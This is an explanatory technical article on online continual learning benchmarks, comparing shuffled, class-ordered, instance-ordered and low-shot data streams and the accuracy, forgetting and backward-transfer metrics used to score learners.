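# Data Orderings in Online Continual Learning Benchmarks: What Shuffled, Class-Ordered, Instance-Ordered and Low-Shot Streams Measure

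## What is online continual learning, and why does the order of the data matter?

Online continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from a stream of labelled examples in a single pass, usually one at a time, and the data need not arrive in random order. The typical case is image recognition on a small device, such as a household robot that learns the objects in a kitchen from its camera, or a phone that learns to recognise its owner's cat from a few photographs. The device has little control over the order of its data. A camera pointed at a mug takes hundreds of pictures of that mug before it takes any of other objects, and ordinary neural networks learn badly from such sequences. Researchers therefore run online learners on the same images in several orders, from a full shuffle to one class at a time, and treat the differences in accuracy as evidence of what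 a learner can do.

Hayes and Kanan (2022), in *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, write the stream as a dataset

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(X_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{\infty},$$

where $X_t$ is an image and $y_t$ its label, the name of a class such as "mug". The learner receives one pair at a time and cannot go back to it later unless it has kept a copy in memory, which is limited. At test time it receives the image alone. Hayes, Cahill and Kanan (2018), in *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning*, had earlier set out much the same conditions and added that new knowledge must be usable at once. An experimenter can then stop the stream after any example and measure accuracy.

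Terms vary, but according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, "streaming" generally means that examples arrive one at a time and "online" that each is seen only once. Work on data orderings mostly requires both. Streaming machine learning, an older field, has similar requirements, which Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) list in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*: a single pass, little computation per example, memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and the ability to predict at any point. However, that field prioritizes accuracy on the current data and accepts forgetting, while continual learning also aims to keep old knowledge.

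Continual learning is much harder when the model isn't told which task a test image belongs to. Many experiments divide the classes into tasks, such as the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. A model that receives the task's number with each test image has only two answers to choose between. It could even keep a separate network for every task and, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, forget nothing. Without the number, it must choose among all the classes it has met. A robot in a kitchen has nobody to tell it the task number or mark where one task ends and the next begins. Yet some methods still rely on these boundaries during training, even where the test withholds them, as Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues note in *Survey on Online Streaming Continual Learning*.

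Conventional, or offline, training lifts nearly all these restrictions. The whole dataset is available from the start, and the training program shuffles it and runs through it many times before anyone uses the model. Incremental batch learning falls between the two. The data come in large portions $B_1, \dots, B_T$, and the model may loop over the current portion as often as it needs to before it is tested. In *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Hayes and Kanan, 2019), one portion of CORe50, a collection of short videos of moving objects, holds 1,200 images from two classes. One portion of ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs, holds 100 classes with about 1,300 images each. The model can shuffle the examples within a portion and repeat those it learned poorly the first time, but an online learner can do either only with the few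 examples it has stored.

### Why shuffling protects an ordinary network

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimize the average error over all training examples. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) states the underlying assumption that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or iid). Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, relies on the same assumption. At each step it computes how a small change in the parameters would alter the error on one or a few examples, and uses this to estimate how the change would alter the average error. With randomly drawn examples, the estimate is noisy but correct on average. But after ten minutes of only mugs, the estimate reflects the error on mugs, so repeated steps produce a network that is good at recognizing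 mugs.

Shuffling prevents this forgetting because every class keeps coming back. An update on a mug may well damage the network's ability to recognise hats, and the damage would remain if the stream never returned to hats. In a shuffled stream, a hat soon follows, and the update on it repairs much of the damage.

The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier material caused by training on later material. Researchers in the 1980s expected some loss. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and co-workers suggested in 1986 that it might be mild, since the many small parameter changes made for a new task could largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after little training on the second, and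 forgot far more than people do in similar circumstances. The same network can learn both sets when training interleaves them, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. Making the parameters harder to change helps a network keep what it has learned but makes it harder to learn anything new, a tension known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

A network that passes once through a shuffled stream can still forget some of what it learned early on. Lee and Storkey's *Chunking* (2023) examines a case in which the data arrive in separate chunks but the distribution never shifts from one chunk to the next. Considerable forgetting still occurs, and it accounts for a large part of the gap between continual and offline training. Shuffling removes the additional, usually much larger, loss that comes from classes disappearing.

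### Forgetting and failing to generalise

A learner can also do badly on a class without having forgotten anything about it. Suppose it has seen mugs only in one training video, of a blue mug on a clear table, and the test images show other mugs, half hidden, in poor light. If it gets these wrong, it may never have been able to recognise them. This is a failure to generalise to new objects or new conditions. Protecting old parameters or training again on the same blue mug can help with forgetting but will do little for a learner that needs more varied mugs or better visual features.

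Both failures appear as low accuracy on a test set, and this ambiguity is the main difficulty in interpreting any benchmark of this kind. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that forgetting is a property of the learner and is distinct from its accuracy. A learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate drop in accuracy, or hold outdated beliefs and still do well. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's own predictions when it updates, and prove that exact Bayesian updating causes none. They also criticise the usual metrics for combining forgetting with backward transfer, where new training improves performance on old material. If training on a video of a second mug improves recognition of the first mug, and training on a run of hats worsens it, the change in accuracy on mugs shows only the net effect. In *Theory on Forgetting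 and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) also treat forgetting separately, deriving one expression for expected forgetting and another for expected generalisation error in linear models with more parameters than data. They find that task order affects both.

Low accuracy in online continual learning can have several causes besides forgetting. One pass through the data may be too little training. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) reports underfitting in most of the methods it compares. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) distinguish classes a learner has forgotten from classes it has not yet learned, since some learners pick up a class only partly when it first appears and reach their best accuracy on it later. They add that accuracy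 over all classes seen so far tends to fall during the stream merely because there are more classes to tell apart. *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) argues that "myopia", a network's tendency to fit itself too narrowly to the classes it is currently seeing, is a more pressing problem than forgetting.

Explaining a low score requires an argument about the stream that produced it. Hayes and Kanan (2022) interpret low accuracy after a stream sorted by class as forgetting, and low accuracy after a stream with one video per class as poor generalisation. Both interpretations are plausible, but forgetting is possible in both streams because no class reappears once it has passed.

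### The frozen backbone

Most of the experiments with controlled orderings narrow the problem by fixing a large part of the network in advance. They split the model into two functions,

$$\hat{y}_t = F(G(X_t)).$$

The backbone $G$ is a convolutional network, a standard type of image model, that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. In Hayes and Kanan's 2022 study, the list has between 512 and 1,280 entries, depending on the network. $F$ is a small classifier that takes the features and predicts the image's class. The experimenters first train $G$ on ImageNet and freeze it, then train only $F$ on the stream.

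Freezing the backbone saves computing time, which is scarce on a phone or a robot. Hayes and Kanan also argued in 2019 that relearning the filters in a network's early layers gains little, because they differ little from one large collection of natural images to another. Freezing also prevents a problem for any classifier that stores summaries of old classes. If the backbone keeps learning, the features of old images shift and the stored summaries become outdated, which Jučas and Pan (2026) describe as semantic drift in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*. Hajizada and colleagues call the frozen backbone the standard protocol for benchmarking online learners, because it isolates the learning algorithm from changes in the features.

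Freezing the backbone also limits what the experiments can show. Forgetting cannot occur inside the backbone, so the results apply to classifiers on fixed features, not to whole networks. The results also depend heavily on how the backbone was trained. A backbone trained on ImageNet's thousand categories may already separate mugs from hats quite well before the stream begins, leaving the classifier little to learn beyond their names. One trained only on the first few classes of the stream and then frozen has features biased towards those classes, as Jučas and Pan point out. They avoid both problems by using a random network that is never trained on images.

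### Seven ways to update the classifier

Seven classifiers recur in this literature, and Hayes and Kanan (2022) ran all of them on the same frozen features. Here $z = G(X)$ denotes the features of the new image, $y$ its label and $k$ any class. The important feature of each update rule is which classes' parameters it changes when an example of class $y$ arrives.

The fine-tuning baseline keeps a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, converts the scores $w_k \cdot z$ into probabilities $p_k$, and takes one gradient step on the new example. Leaving aside refinements such as momentum, the step is

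$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y])\,z,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The correct class moves towards $z$ and every other class moves away from it. For an old image with features $z'$, the score of its own class $k$ thus changes by $-\eta\,p_k\,(z \cdot z')$, which is a loss whenever the two images have overlapping features. A long run of mugs repeats that subtraction hundreds of times. Nothing in the rule guards against it, which is why the method serves as a baseline.

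The online perceptron changes fewer parameters. It sets a class's weight vector to the first example of that class and afterwards learns only from mistakes. When it misclassifies $z$, it adds $z$ to the weights of the correct class and subtracts $z$ from those of the wrong class with the highest score:

$$w_y \leftarrow w_y + z, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i - z.$$

An old class suffers, then, only when it wins wrongly.

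Nearest class mean (NCM) keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the features of each class and a count $c_k$ of its examples:

$$\mu_y \leftarrow \frac{c_y\,\mu_y + z}{c_y + 1}, \qquad c_y \leftarrow c_y + 1.$$

A nearest-class-mean classifier assigns a test image to the class with the closest average. A training image of a mug changes only the mug average, so later classes cannot overwrite that average, though their own averages may be close to it.

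Streaming one-vs-rest stores the same averages and counts but predicts differently. For each class $k$, it also computes a vector for all the other classes, $\tilde{\mu}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \neq k} c_i\,\mu_i$, where $N$ is the total number of examples. It then takes the dot products $d_k = z \cdot \mu_k$ and $\tilde{d}_k = z \cdot \tilde{\mu}_k$ and chooses the class with the largest $d_k/(d_k + \tilde{d}_k)$.

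For each class, streaming naive Bayes keeps a running variance of every feature as well as the class average, so features that vary widely within a class count for less. It treats the features as independent, although in a real network they often are not. Here too, each example changes only the record of its own class.

Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) drops the independence assumption. Alongside the averages it maintains one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how features vary together around their class averages. After $t$ examples, and before the average of class $y$ moves, the update in the 2019 paper by Hayes and Kanan is

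$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{t\,\Sigma + \Delta}{t+1}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z - \mu_y)(z - \mu_y)^{\top}.$$

To predict, it computes $\Lambda = [(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon I]^{-1}$, the inverse of a slightly smoothed version of the matrix, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, and picks the class with the highest score $\mu_k^{\top}\Lambda z - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^{\top}\Lambda\mu_k$. If $\Sigma$ is replaced by the identity matrix, this reduces to NCM. All classes share $\Sigma$, so a new class can change decisions about old ones, but only gradually. $\Sigma$ also depends somewhat on the order of the classes, and Jučas and Pan remove this dependence by storing plain sums.

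Replay, which the older literature calls rehearsal, uses the same gradient step as the fine-tuning baseline but adds stored examples to each update. The learner keeps a buffer of past examples, shared equally among the classes seen so far. For each new example, it draws 50 at random from the buffer and makes one update on all 51, which restores some of the mixing found in a shuffled stream. When the buffer is full, the new example replaces a random one from the class with the most entries. Hayes and colleagues describe the original form of rehearsal as storing every example seen, which would eventually exceed a small device's memory. The 2022 study limits the buffer to either 20 or 2 examples per class. With 40 classes and 1,280 features, the larger buffer holds about a million numbers, compared with about 1.6 million for SLDA's matrix and about 51,000 for the averages that make up NCM.

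## How is each kind of stream built?

Two properties of a stream matter most for a classifier that learns from it in one pass: whether a class reappears after the stream has moved on to other classes, and whether the nearly identical frames of a video arrive in a row. The five orders in this literature combine these properties differently, as an example with twelve images can show.

Suppose a dataset has two classes, mugs and hats, with two objects in each class and one three-frame video of each object. M1a, M1b and M1c are the frames of the first mug, in recording order. M2a to M2c show the second mug, H1a to H1c the first hat, and H2a to H2c the second hat. The test images never enter the stream.

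### Five streams from twelve frames

For iid order, the experimenter shuffles all twelve frames together. One possible draw is

H2c M1a H1b M2c M2a H1a M1c H2b H1c M2b H2a M1b

In a shuffled stream, frames of the same object stay together only by chance. Both classes keep returning, and in this draw neither mugs nor hats are absent for more than two frames in a row. The learner gets all the data. Hayes and colleagues concede in their 2018 paper on replay that a robot is unlikely to encounter such a stream, but it resembles ordinary training and should be the easiest of the orders.

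Class-iid order takes two shuffles. The experimenter draws the order of the classes and then shuffles the images inside each class (strokes mark the breaks):

H1b H2a H2c H1a H2b H1c / M2b M1c M1a M2c M1b M2a

The class-ordered stream puts all the hat frames in one block and all the mug frames in another, with frames of the two mugs shuffled together within their block. Once a block ends, its class never returns. The learner again gets all twelve frames, and within each block it sees a fair sample of the class.

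In instance order the unit is the video. The experimenter shuffles the four videos and leaves the frames of each in time order:

M1a M1b M1c / H2a H2b H2c / M2a M2b M2c / H1a H1b H1c

The stream still contains all the data. Mugs come back in the third video, but with a different mug, and the first mug never reappears. This repetition does less to counter forgetting than repetition in a shuffled stream. When the fine-tuning baseline takes a gradient step on an image of mug 2, the mug score for an image of mug 1 rises only to the extent that the two images' features overlap. Training on the second mug may therefore reverse only part of the drop in that score caused by training on hats.

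Four videos can be ordered in 24 ways, and in 8 of them both objects of one class come before both objects of the other, so no class returns. This share is high only because the dataset is tiny. iCubWorld 1.0, a collection of object videos that several of these papers use, has ten classes with three training objects each, and a random shuffle of those thirty videos will practically never keep every class in one block.

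Class-instance order rules out returning classes by design. The experimenter draws the order of the classes, then the order of the videos inside each class:

M2a M2b M2c M1a M1b M1c / H1a H1b H1c H2a H2b H2c

The stream keeps each video's frames together and each class's videos together. The learner gets all the data, but no class or object comes back. This order differs from class-iid order only within each class, so running a learner on both shows how much showing each object's frames consecutively affects the learner when old classes are absent in both cases.

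Low-shot instance order keeps one video of one object from each class and drops the rest:

M1a M1b M1c / H2a H2b H2c

In low-shot order, the learner gets six frames, half the data, and no class returns because each class has only one video. This is the same as class-instance order on a dataset with one object per class. Moving from instance order to low-shot order therefore both reduces the data and stops classes from returning. A class-instance stream of all the videos would separate the two effects, but Hayes and Kanan, who introduced low-shot order in 2022, ran only instance and low-shot instance order on their videos.

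Those videos come from OpenLORIS, a dataset of household objects recorded with a camera on a robot. It covers 121 objects in 40 classes. Its makers filmed every object under four varying conditions (clutter, lighting, occlusion and the object's size in the frame), with nine sessions for each. That gives 36 videos per object and 4,356 in total, including those used for testing. A low-shot stream contains only 40, so it leaves out far more than half of the videos. After each one, the experimenter tests the learner on all test images of the classes seen so far. These images show the objects from the stream under other conditions, as well as other objects of the same classes.

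OpenLORIS classes have between one and nine objects each, so in the full instance order, a class with only one object can't return with a new one. Hayes and Kanan's example of this order is a video of mug 1, then one of hat 3, then one of mug 2. The example doesn't show whether the many videos of mug 1 stay together or are scattered through the stream. If they are scattered, individual objects return as well as classes.

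### From three orders to five

*New Metrics and Experimental Paradigms for Continual Learning*, a 2018 workshop paper by Hayes, Kemker and colleagues, included three of the five orders: unordered, ordered by class, and organised in time by object. It defined continual learning as incremental batch learning with one example per batch, each seen only once. The experimenter tests the learner after every $n$ examples but does not reveal $n$ to it, so the learner cannot time its updates to suit the tests.

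The paper's example of an object-based stream is 100 images of one dog, then 50 of a cat, 200 of a second cat and 83 of another dog. The number of images per object varies, as it would for a robot moving around a house. The datasets are more even, and iCubWorld 1.0, for example, has about 200 frames of each object.

In the same year, Hayes and colleagues' replay paper divided the class-ordered stream into two kinds. The workshop paper had required only that data be ordered by class. The replay paper specified a random shuffle within each class, which makes class-iid order, and added class-instance order. The workshop paper had already described a class-instance stream to illustrate what a robot meets: several views of one object of class A, then views of another object of class A, then class B. However, none of its three experiments required that order.

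The two papers also define instance order slightly differently. In Hayes and colleagues' workshop version, the robot may not see an object again "for a while", so the object could return later. In the replay paper, only the object's class can return.

Adding class-instance order made the design a two-by-two grid, defined by whether classes return later in the stream and whether frames arrive shuffled or in time order. Only video can be streamed in all four orders, so the replay paper ran all four on iCubWorld 1.0 and CORe50, but only iid and class-iid order on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with about 30 training images each.

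Hayes and Kanan tested different orderings on different datasets. They used iid and class-iid order on Places-365, which has 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 classes, and on a smaller version of it with very uneven class sizes. They used instance and low-shot instance order only on OpenLORIS, which has videos of objects in 40 classes. If a learner does better on OpenLORIS than on the class-iid stream, the cause may be the order, the images, or the number of classes, since 40 classes are easier to tell apart than 365.

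The low-shot order is meant to reflect a practical situation in which a user takes a few pictures of a cat on a couch and wants the classifier to recognise the same cat elsewhere in the house. The test is harder than this because it also contains other objects of the same class, which in this example would be other cats.

The appendix to the same study limits training data in another way, using F-SIOL-310, a set of 620 still images of 310 objects in 22 classes. Hayes and Kanan drew 5 or 10 training images per class at random, presented them in class-iid order and tested on all the rest. Each stream has only 110 or 220 images, but they show a variety of objects. A class has about 14 objects on average, with two images each, so five random images will usually show four or five different objects. A low-shot video has many more frames but only one object. "Low-shot" can therefore mean few images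 or few objects, and a learner that does well with one may do badly with the other.

*Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (Loo, Liew and Wermter, 2023) adopts the whole protocol, including F-SIOL-310, to test a classifier that stores several prototypes per class and can show a user the training images behind a prediction.

### Class-iid order and the class-incremental scenario

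Researchers commonly divide continual learning into three scenarios according to what the model must answer at test time and whether it receives the task's number. "Class-incremental" is one of these scenarios, not another name for class-iid order. The usual example for all three is the sequence of digit pairs mentioned earlier, which divides MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks.

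The test is task-incremental if the model is given the task's number, so that it only has to pick between two digits. If the model isn't given the number, the test is class-incremental, and by the end the model has to pick among all ten digits. This lowers the chance that a random guess is right from one in two to one in ten. *Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (Banerjee, Verma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example to explain this difference. In the domain-incremental scenario, the possible answers stay the same while the images change. For example, the model might have to decide whether a digit is even or odd for every pair in turn, again without the task's number.

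An order fixes the sequence of the training images but not the test question. A class-iid stream of MNIST, with all the 0s, then all the 1s and so on, could precede any of the three tests. The experimenter could ask which digit an image shows, with or without a hint about the pair it belongs to, or only whether the digit is even. The question "which of all the classes so far?" can also follow any of the five orders. When it follows an instance-ordered stream, the model still has to choose among all the classes it has met, even though those classes kept returning during training.

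A task-incremental test is useless when every task consists of a single class, because the task number identifies the class. Hayes and Kanan withhold the task number because supplying it takes extra annotation, which may not be available in some applications.

Most class-incremental benchmarks use incremental batch learning, in which training data arrives in batches of several classes and the model usually makes many passes through each batch. *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks* (Wolfe and Kyrillidis, 2022) calls this batch-incremental learning.

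Within a batch of several classes, shuffling has its usual effect, and the network has to learn features that distinguish all the classes in the batch. A stream that presents one class at a time has neither benefit. When ImageNet's thousand classes are split into ten batches, about a tenth of all pairs of classes share a batch and the stream switches batches nine times, whereas with one class at a time no pair appears together and the stream switches 999 times.

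The repeated passes also help. Wolfe and Kyrillidis, like Hayes and Kanan, cite earlier experiments in which methods designed for large batches did worse when the batches were smaller or the examples came one at a time. A high score on a batch-incremental benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a class-iid stream.

Wolfe and Kyrillidis's own "class-incremental streaming" lies between the two. Classes arrive one after another, and the learner updates on one new example at a time. The experiments nevertheless divide CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into batches of 20 classes, and ImageNet into batches of 100. These batches determine when the tests take place. The competing methods also train offline on data from the first batch before streaming begins, then receive that data again in the stream.

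### One name, several streams

Banerjee and colleagues use the four names from the replay paper, which they cite, but build some of the streams differently. Their "streaming class iid" order allows one or more classes at a time. At each step, they shuffle together two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, or ten classes from CIFAR-100. With the mugs and hats, the two-class version would shuffle all twelve frames together, producing iid order.

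Their "streaming instance" order changes even more. The stream shows 50 frames of one object, then 50 of the next, and after the last object goes back to the first for its next 50. An object in iCubWorld 1.0 has about 200 frames, so it appears some four times where the replay paper would show it once. With turns of a single frame, the toy dataset gives

M1a / H1a / M2a / H2a / M1b / H1b / M2b / H2b / M1c / H1c / M2c / H2c

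and almost nothing remains of the long runs that make instance order difficult. Banerjee and colleagues also begin with offline training on a random tenth of the frames. That is about 600 frames from 30 objects, so the model has almost certainly seen every object before the stream starts. For class-iid and class-instance order on the same data, they begin with offline training on the first two classes instead.

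Papers also differ in what they call the learning settings. Hayes and colleagues' workshop paper uses "continual learning" for what the replay paper calls "streaming learning". Banerjee and colleagues call methods "online" if they receive many examples at a time and "streaming" if they receive one. Wolfe and Kyrillidis use "online learning" for any sequential training.

Low-shot order is the hardest to define because Loo and colleagues describe it in two ways in the same paper. When they describe the protocol, they say the learner receives "only one training video from each object instance and category". Read literally, this means one video of every object, which would be 121 videos in OpenLORIS instead of 40, and a class with several objects could reappear later in the stream. In the toy dataset, where each object has only one video, the stream would contain all twelve frames and be the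 same as instance order. But in their results section, they describe one object from each class, as Hayes and Kanan do.

The results section is probably right. For the seven older classifiers, Loo and colleagues report low-shot scores combining accuracy, size and running time that match Hayes and Kanan's figures to the last decimal place, so at least those scores must come from the stream with one object per class. If the new classifier had trained on a video of every object, it would have had three times as many videos as the older ones.

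The table uses the replay paper's definitions for the first four orders and Hayes and Kanan's definition for the low-shot order. The last column counts the different streams possible with the toy dataset. For the low-shot order, the count includes the choice of object.

| Order | What the experimenter shuffles | What stays together | Does a class return? | Does an object return? | Training data used | Possible toy streams |
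|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iid | All images | Nothing | Yes, throughout | Yes | All | 479,001,600 |
| class-iid | Classes, then images within each class | All images of a class | No | Only within its class's block | All | 1,036,800 |
| instance | Videos of single objects | Frames of a video, in time order | Usually, with another object | No | All | 24 |
| class-instance | Classes, then videos within each class | Frames of a video, and all videos of a class | No | No | All | 8 |
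| low-shot instance | The chosen videos, one per class | Frames of a video, in time order | No | No | One video of one object per class | 8 |

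## How are forgetting and generalisation turned into scores?

Almost every score for these streams is computed from one table of accuracies. The experimenter pauses the stream at several points, tests the learner on each class separately and records the results as a row. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* defined such a table in 2017 with one row per task, and noted that testing after every example would give a full learning curve.

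All the formulas can be illustrated with a small invented example, in which a learner goes through a class-ordered stream of mugs, hats, bottles and gloves. The test set has the same number of images of each class. The entry $a_{i,j}$ is the learner's accuracy on class $j$ just after it has finished class $i$.

| After training on | Mugs | Hats | Bottles | Gloves | Mean over classes seen | Mean over full test set |
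|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Hats | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Bottles | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Gloves | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The zeros occur because the learner cannot predict a class it has not yet seen. The 1.00 in the first row is also guaranteed, because "mug" is the only answer the learner can give, so it labels every mug correctly.

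### Accuracy at the end and along the way

Final accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$A_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{n,j} = \frac{0.40+0.50+0.40+0.90}{4} = 0.55.$$

Before the end, the experimenter has to choose between testing on the classes seen so far and testing on the full test set:

$$A_i^{\text{seen}} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_{i,j}, \qquad A_i^{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{i,j} = \frac{i}{n}\,A_i^{\text{seen}}.$$

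The learner's score falls from 1.00 to 0.55 when it is tested on the classes seen so far, but rises from 0.25 to 0.55 when it is tested on the full test set. The two measures become the same once every class has appeared. In 2022, Hayes and Kanan used the full test set for instance order and the classes seen so far for low-shot order, but their final accuracies for both orders were computed on the same test images.

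Averaging a column gives the average accuracy over the stream, which is 0.738 for the classes seen so far and 0.419 for the full test set. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* tests after every small batch and calls the version for tasks seen so far "average anytime accuracy". It also computes a worst-case accuracy, which combines the accuracy on the current task with the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the learner finished it.

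These running scores can separate learners that have nearly the same final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, plain replay ended at 28.2% and a replay method with a nearest-class-mean classifier at 28.3%. The second method had higher average anytime accuracy (42.1% against 36.6%) and higher worst-case accuracy (20.3% against 12.5%). Plain replay's accuracy dropped sharply at each change of task and then recovered, which cannot be seen from a test at the end.

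An average over the stream also flatters a learner that forgets, because the early tests involve few classes. A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples only to constrain its updates, finished the same stream at 3.1% but averaged 10.4%. (Another running score, the accuracy of each prediction made just before its label arrives, is used mainly for streams in natural time order.)

### Forgetting and backward transfer

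The usual forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For each class except the last, it subtracts the final accuracy from the best accuracy at any earlier test:

$$F_n = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(\max_{l<n} a_{l,j} - a_{n,j}\Big).$$

In the example, the losses are 0.60 for mugs, 0.20 for hats and 0.40 for bottles, so average forgetting is 0.40.

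Backward transfer, from the 2017 paper, compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the learner finished the class:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\big(a_{n,j} - a_{j,j}\big).$$

This gives −0.60, −0.10 and −0.40, or −0.367 on average. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later training helped. The two measures differ for hats, which rose from 0.60 to 0.70 before falling to 0.50. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the peak because the backward-transfer formula misses such gains during the stream. However, the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so frequent testing inflates the forgetting measure.

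Newer papers use the same names for different quantities. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware classification, averages the change from $a_{j,j}$ over every later test instead of only the last one, which changes the example's score from −0.367 to −0.267. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (2025) defines a "forgetting rate" that subtracts in the same direction as backward transfer, so forgetting is negative. It also includes the classes of the last task, which cannot have been forgotten yet, and gives −0.275 in the example. The same table of accuracies therefore gives 0.40, −0.367, −0.267 or −0.275, depending on the formula.

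Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a class the learner has not reached yet. The 2017 formula is

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\big(a_{j-1,j} - b_j\big),$$

where $b_j$ is the accuracy of the untrained network on class $j$. The formula makes sense when the learner knows the task number and can guess among that task's answers. On a stream with one new class at a time, $a_{j-1,j}$ is always zero. If the untrained network guesses among all four classes, forward transfer is −0.25 for every learner.

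On class-ordered streams, the forgetting measure also picks up the drop in accuracy that comes merely from having more classes to tell apart. The fall on mugs from 1.00 to 0.80 when the hats arrive may be nothing more than that. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation* therefore advises against the usual measure whenever the number of classes grows, and uses cumulative forgetting instead:

$$F^{\Sigma}_n = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(\max_{i} b_k^i - b_k^n\Big).$$

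Here $b_k^i$ is the accuracy at test $i$ on all images of the first $k$ classes when only those $k$ classes count as possible answers. For mugs alone there is one possible answer, so $b_1$ stays at 1.00 and the apparent loss of 0.60 disappears. Computing the accuracy for mugs and hats together requires the learner's raw score for each class, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

The two measures gave opposite results for the same runs on CIFAR-100. The usual measure rose steadily through the stream, while the cumulative measure showed a modest improvement on old classes for most methods. The likely reason is that the underfitting mentioned earlier left room to improve on old tasks.

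### Low forgetting can hide poor learning

Suppose a second learner learns the mugs and learns nothing after that. Every row of its table is 1.00, 0, 0, 0. Its forgetting and backward transfer are zero because its accuracy on the mugs never drops and it never learns the hats, bottles and gloves. Its final accuracy is 0.25. The first learner has a forgetting score of 0.40 but a final accuracy of 0.55, so ranking the two by forgetting would put the less accurate one first.

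The 2017 paper tested such a learner, which used a separate small network for each of 20 tasks. The images were digits rotated by different angles. Because the networks were separate, the learner's backward transfer was necessarily zero, but its final accuracy was only 0.56. The paper's own method, which stores examples and blocks updates that would raise the error on them, reached 0.86.

In one experiment in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017), each session scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits in a new way. GeppNet, which stores and replays all its training data, kept 91% of the offline network's accuracy on the first session, averaged over the later tests, but reached only 24% accuracy on new sessions just after training on them. A network with no protection against forgetting kept 43% by the same measure and learned new sessions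 almost perfectly. Its overall score was 0.702, compared with 0.364 for GeppNet.

A forgetting score therefore needs a measure of learning beside it. The simplest is learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal entries $a_{j,j}$, which is 0.825 in the example. Chaudhry and colleagues instead measure "intransigence", the shortfall against a reference model trained on all the data so far:

$$I_k = a_k^{*} - a_{k,k},$$

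where $a_k^{*}$ is the reference model's accuracy on class $k$. If that model scores 0.95 on hats, the first learner's intransigence on hats is 0.35 and the second learner's is 0.95.

A bias towards the latest class can distort both measures on class-ordered streams. A learner that labels everything a glove while training on gloves has perfect accuracy on gloves. If the reference model scores 0.88 on gloves, the first learner's 0.90 gives an intransigence of −0.02. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative values as a benefit from earlier learning, but a bias towards the latest class can also produce them.

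Neither measure isolates generalisation, and no standard formula does. Isolating it would require measuring accuracy separately on new views of the training objects and on objects the learner has never seen.

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 report final average accuracy and a measure of forgetting. *TypiCore* (2026), which uses time-series data, also reports learning accuracy and a stability score, and averages all scores over five random class orders. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* adds the gap between results on the best and worst class orders.

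Recent results also show that a method can have higher final accuracy and yet forget more. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing examples for a replay buffer. On a version of CIFAR-100 with uneven class sizes, its method reached a final accuracy of 54.88% with forgetting of 0.082, while an older selection method reached 46.54% with forgetting of 0.022. The older method lost less accuracy because its accuracies had never been as high. The models received the task number at test time, so the difference cannot be due to a growing number of possible answers.

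The same two scores are also used for language-model agents. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept a language model frozen and let the prompts, memories and skills around it change over six kinds of household task in a text-based simulator. The version that allowed updates to damage old skills had the highest final average, 62.98%, and the highest forgetting, 10.94%. A version that rejected any update that caused failures on a sample of previously solved tasks reached 61.74% with forgetting of 2.64%, a result most users would probably prefer. The results give no forgetting score for an agent that never changed, which had a final average of 47.12%.

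### Why shuffled streams need a different comparison

All these forgetting measures require a point at which the learner has finished one class or task and moved on. A shuffled stream has no such point because every class keeps returning, so the 2017 paper reports a final accuracy of 0.83 for its shuffled baseline and leaves backward transfer blank.

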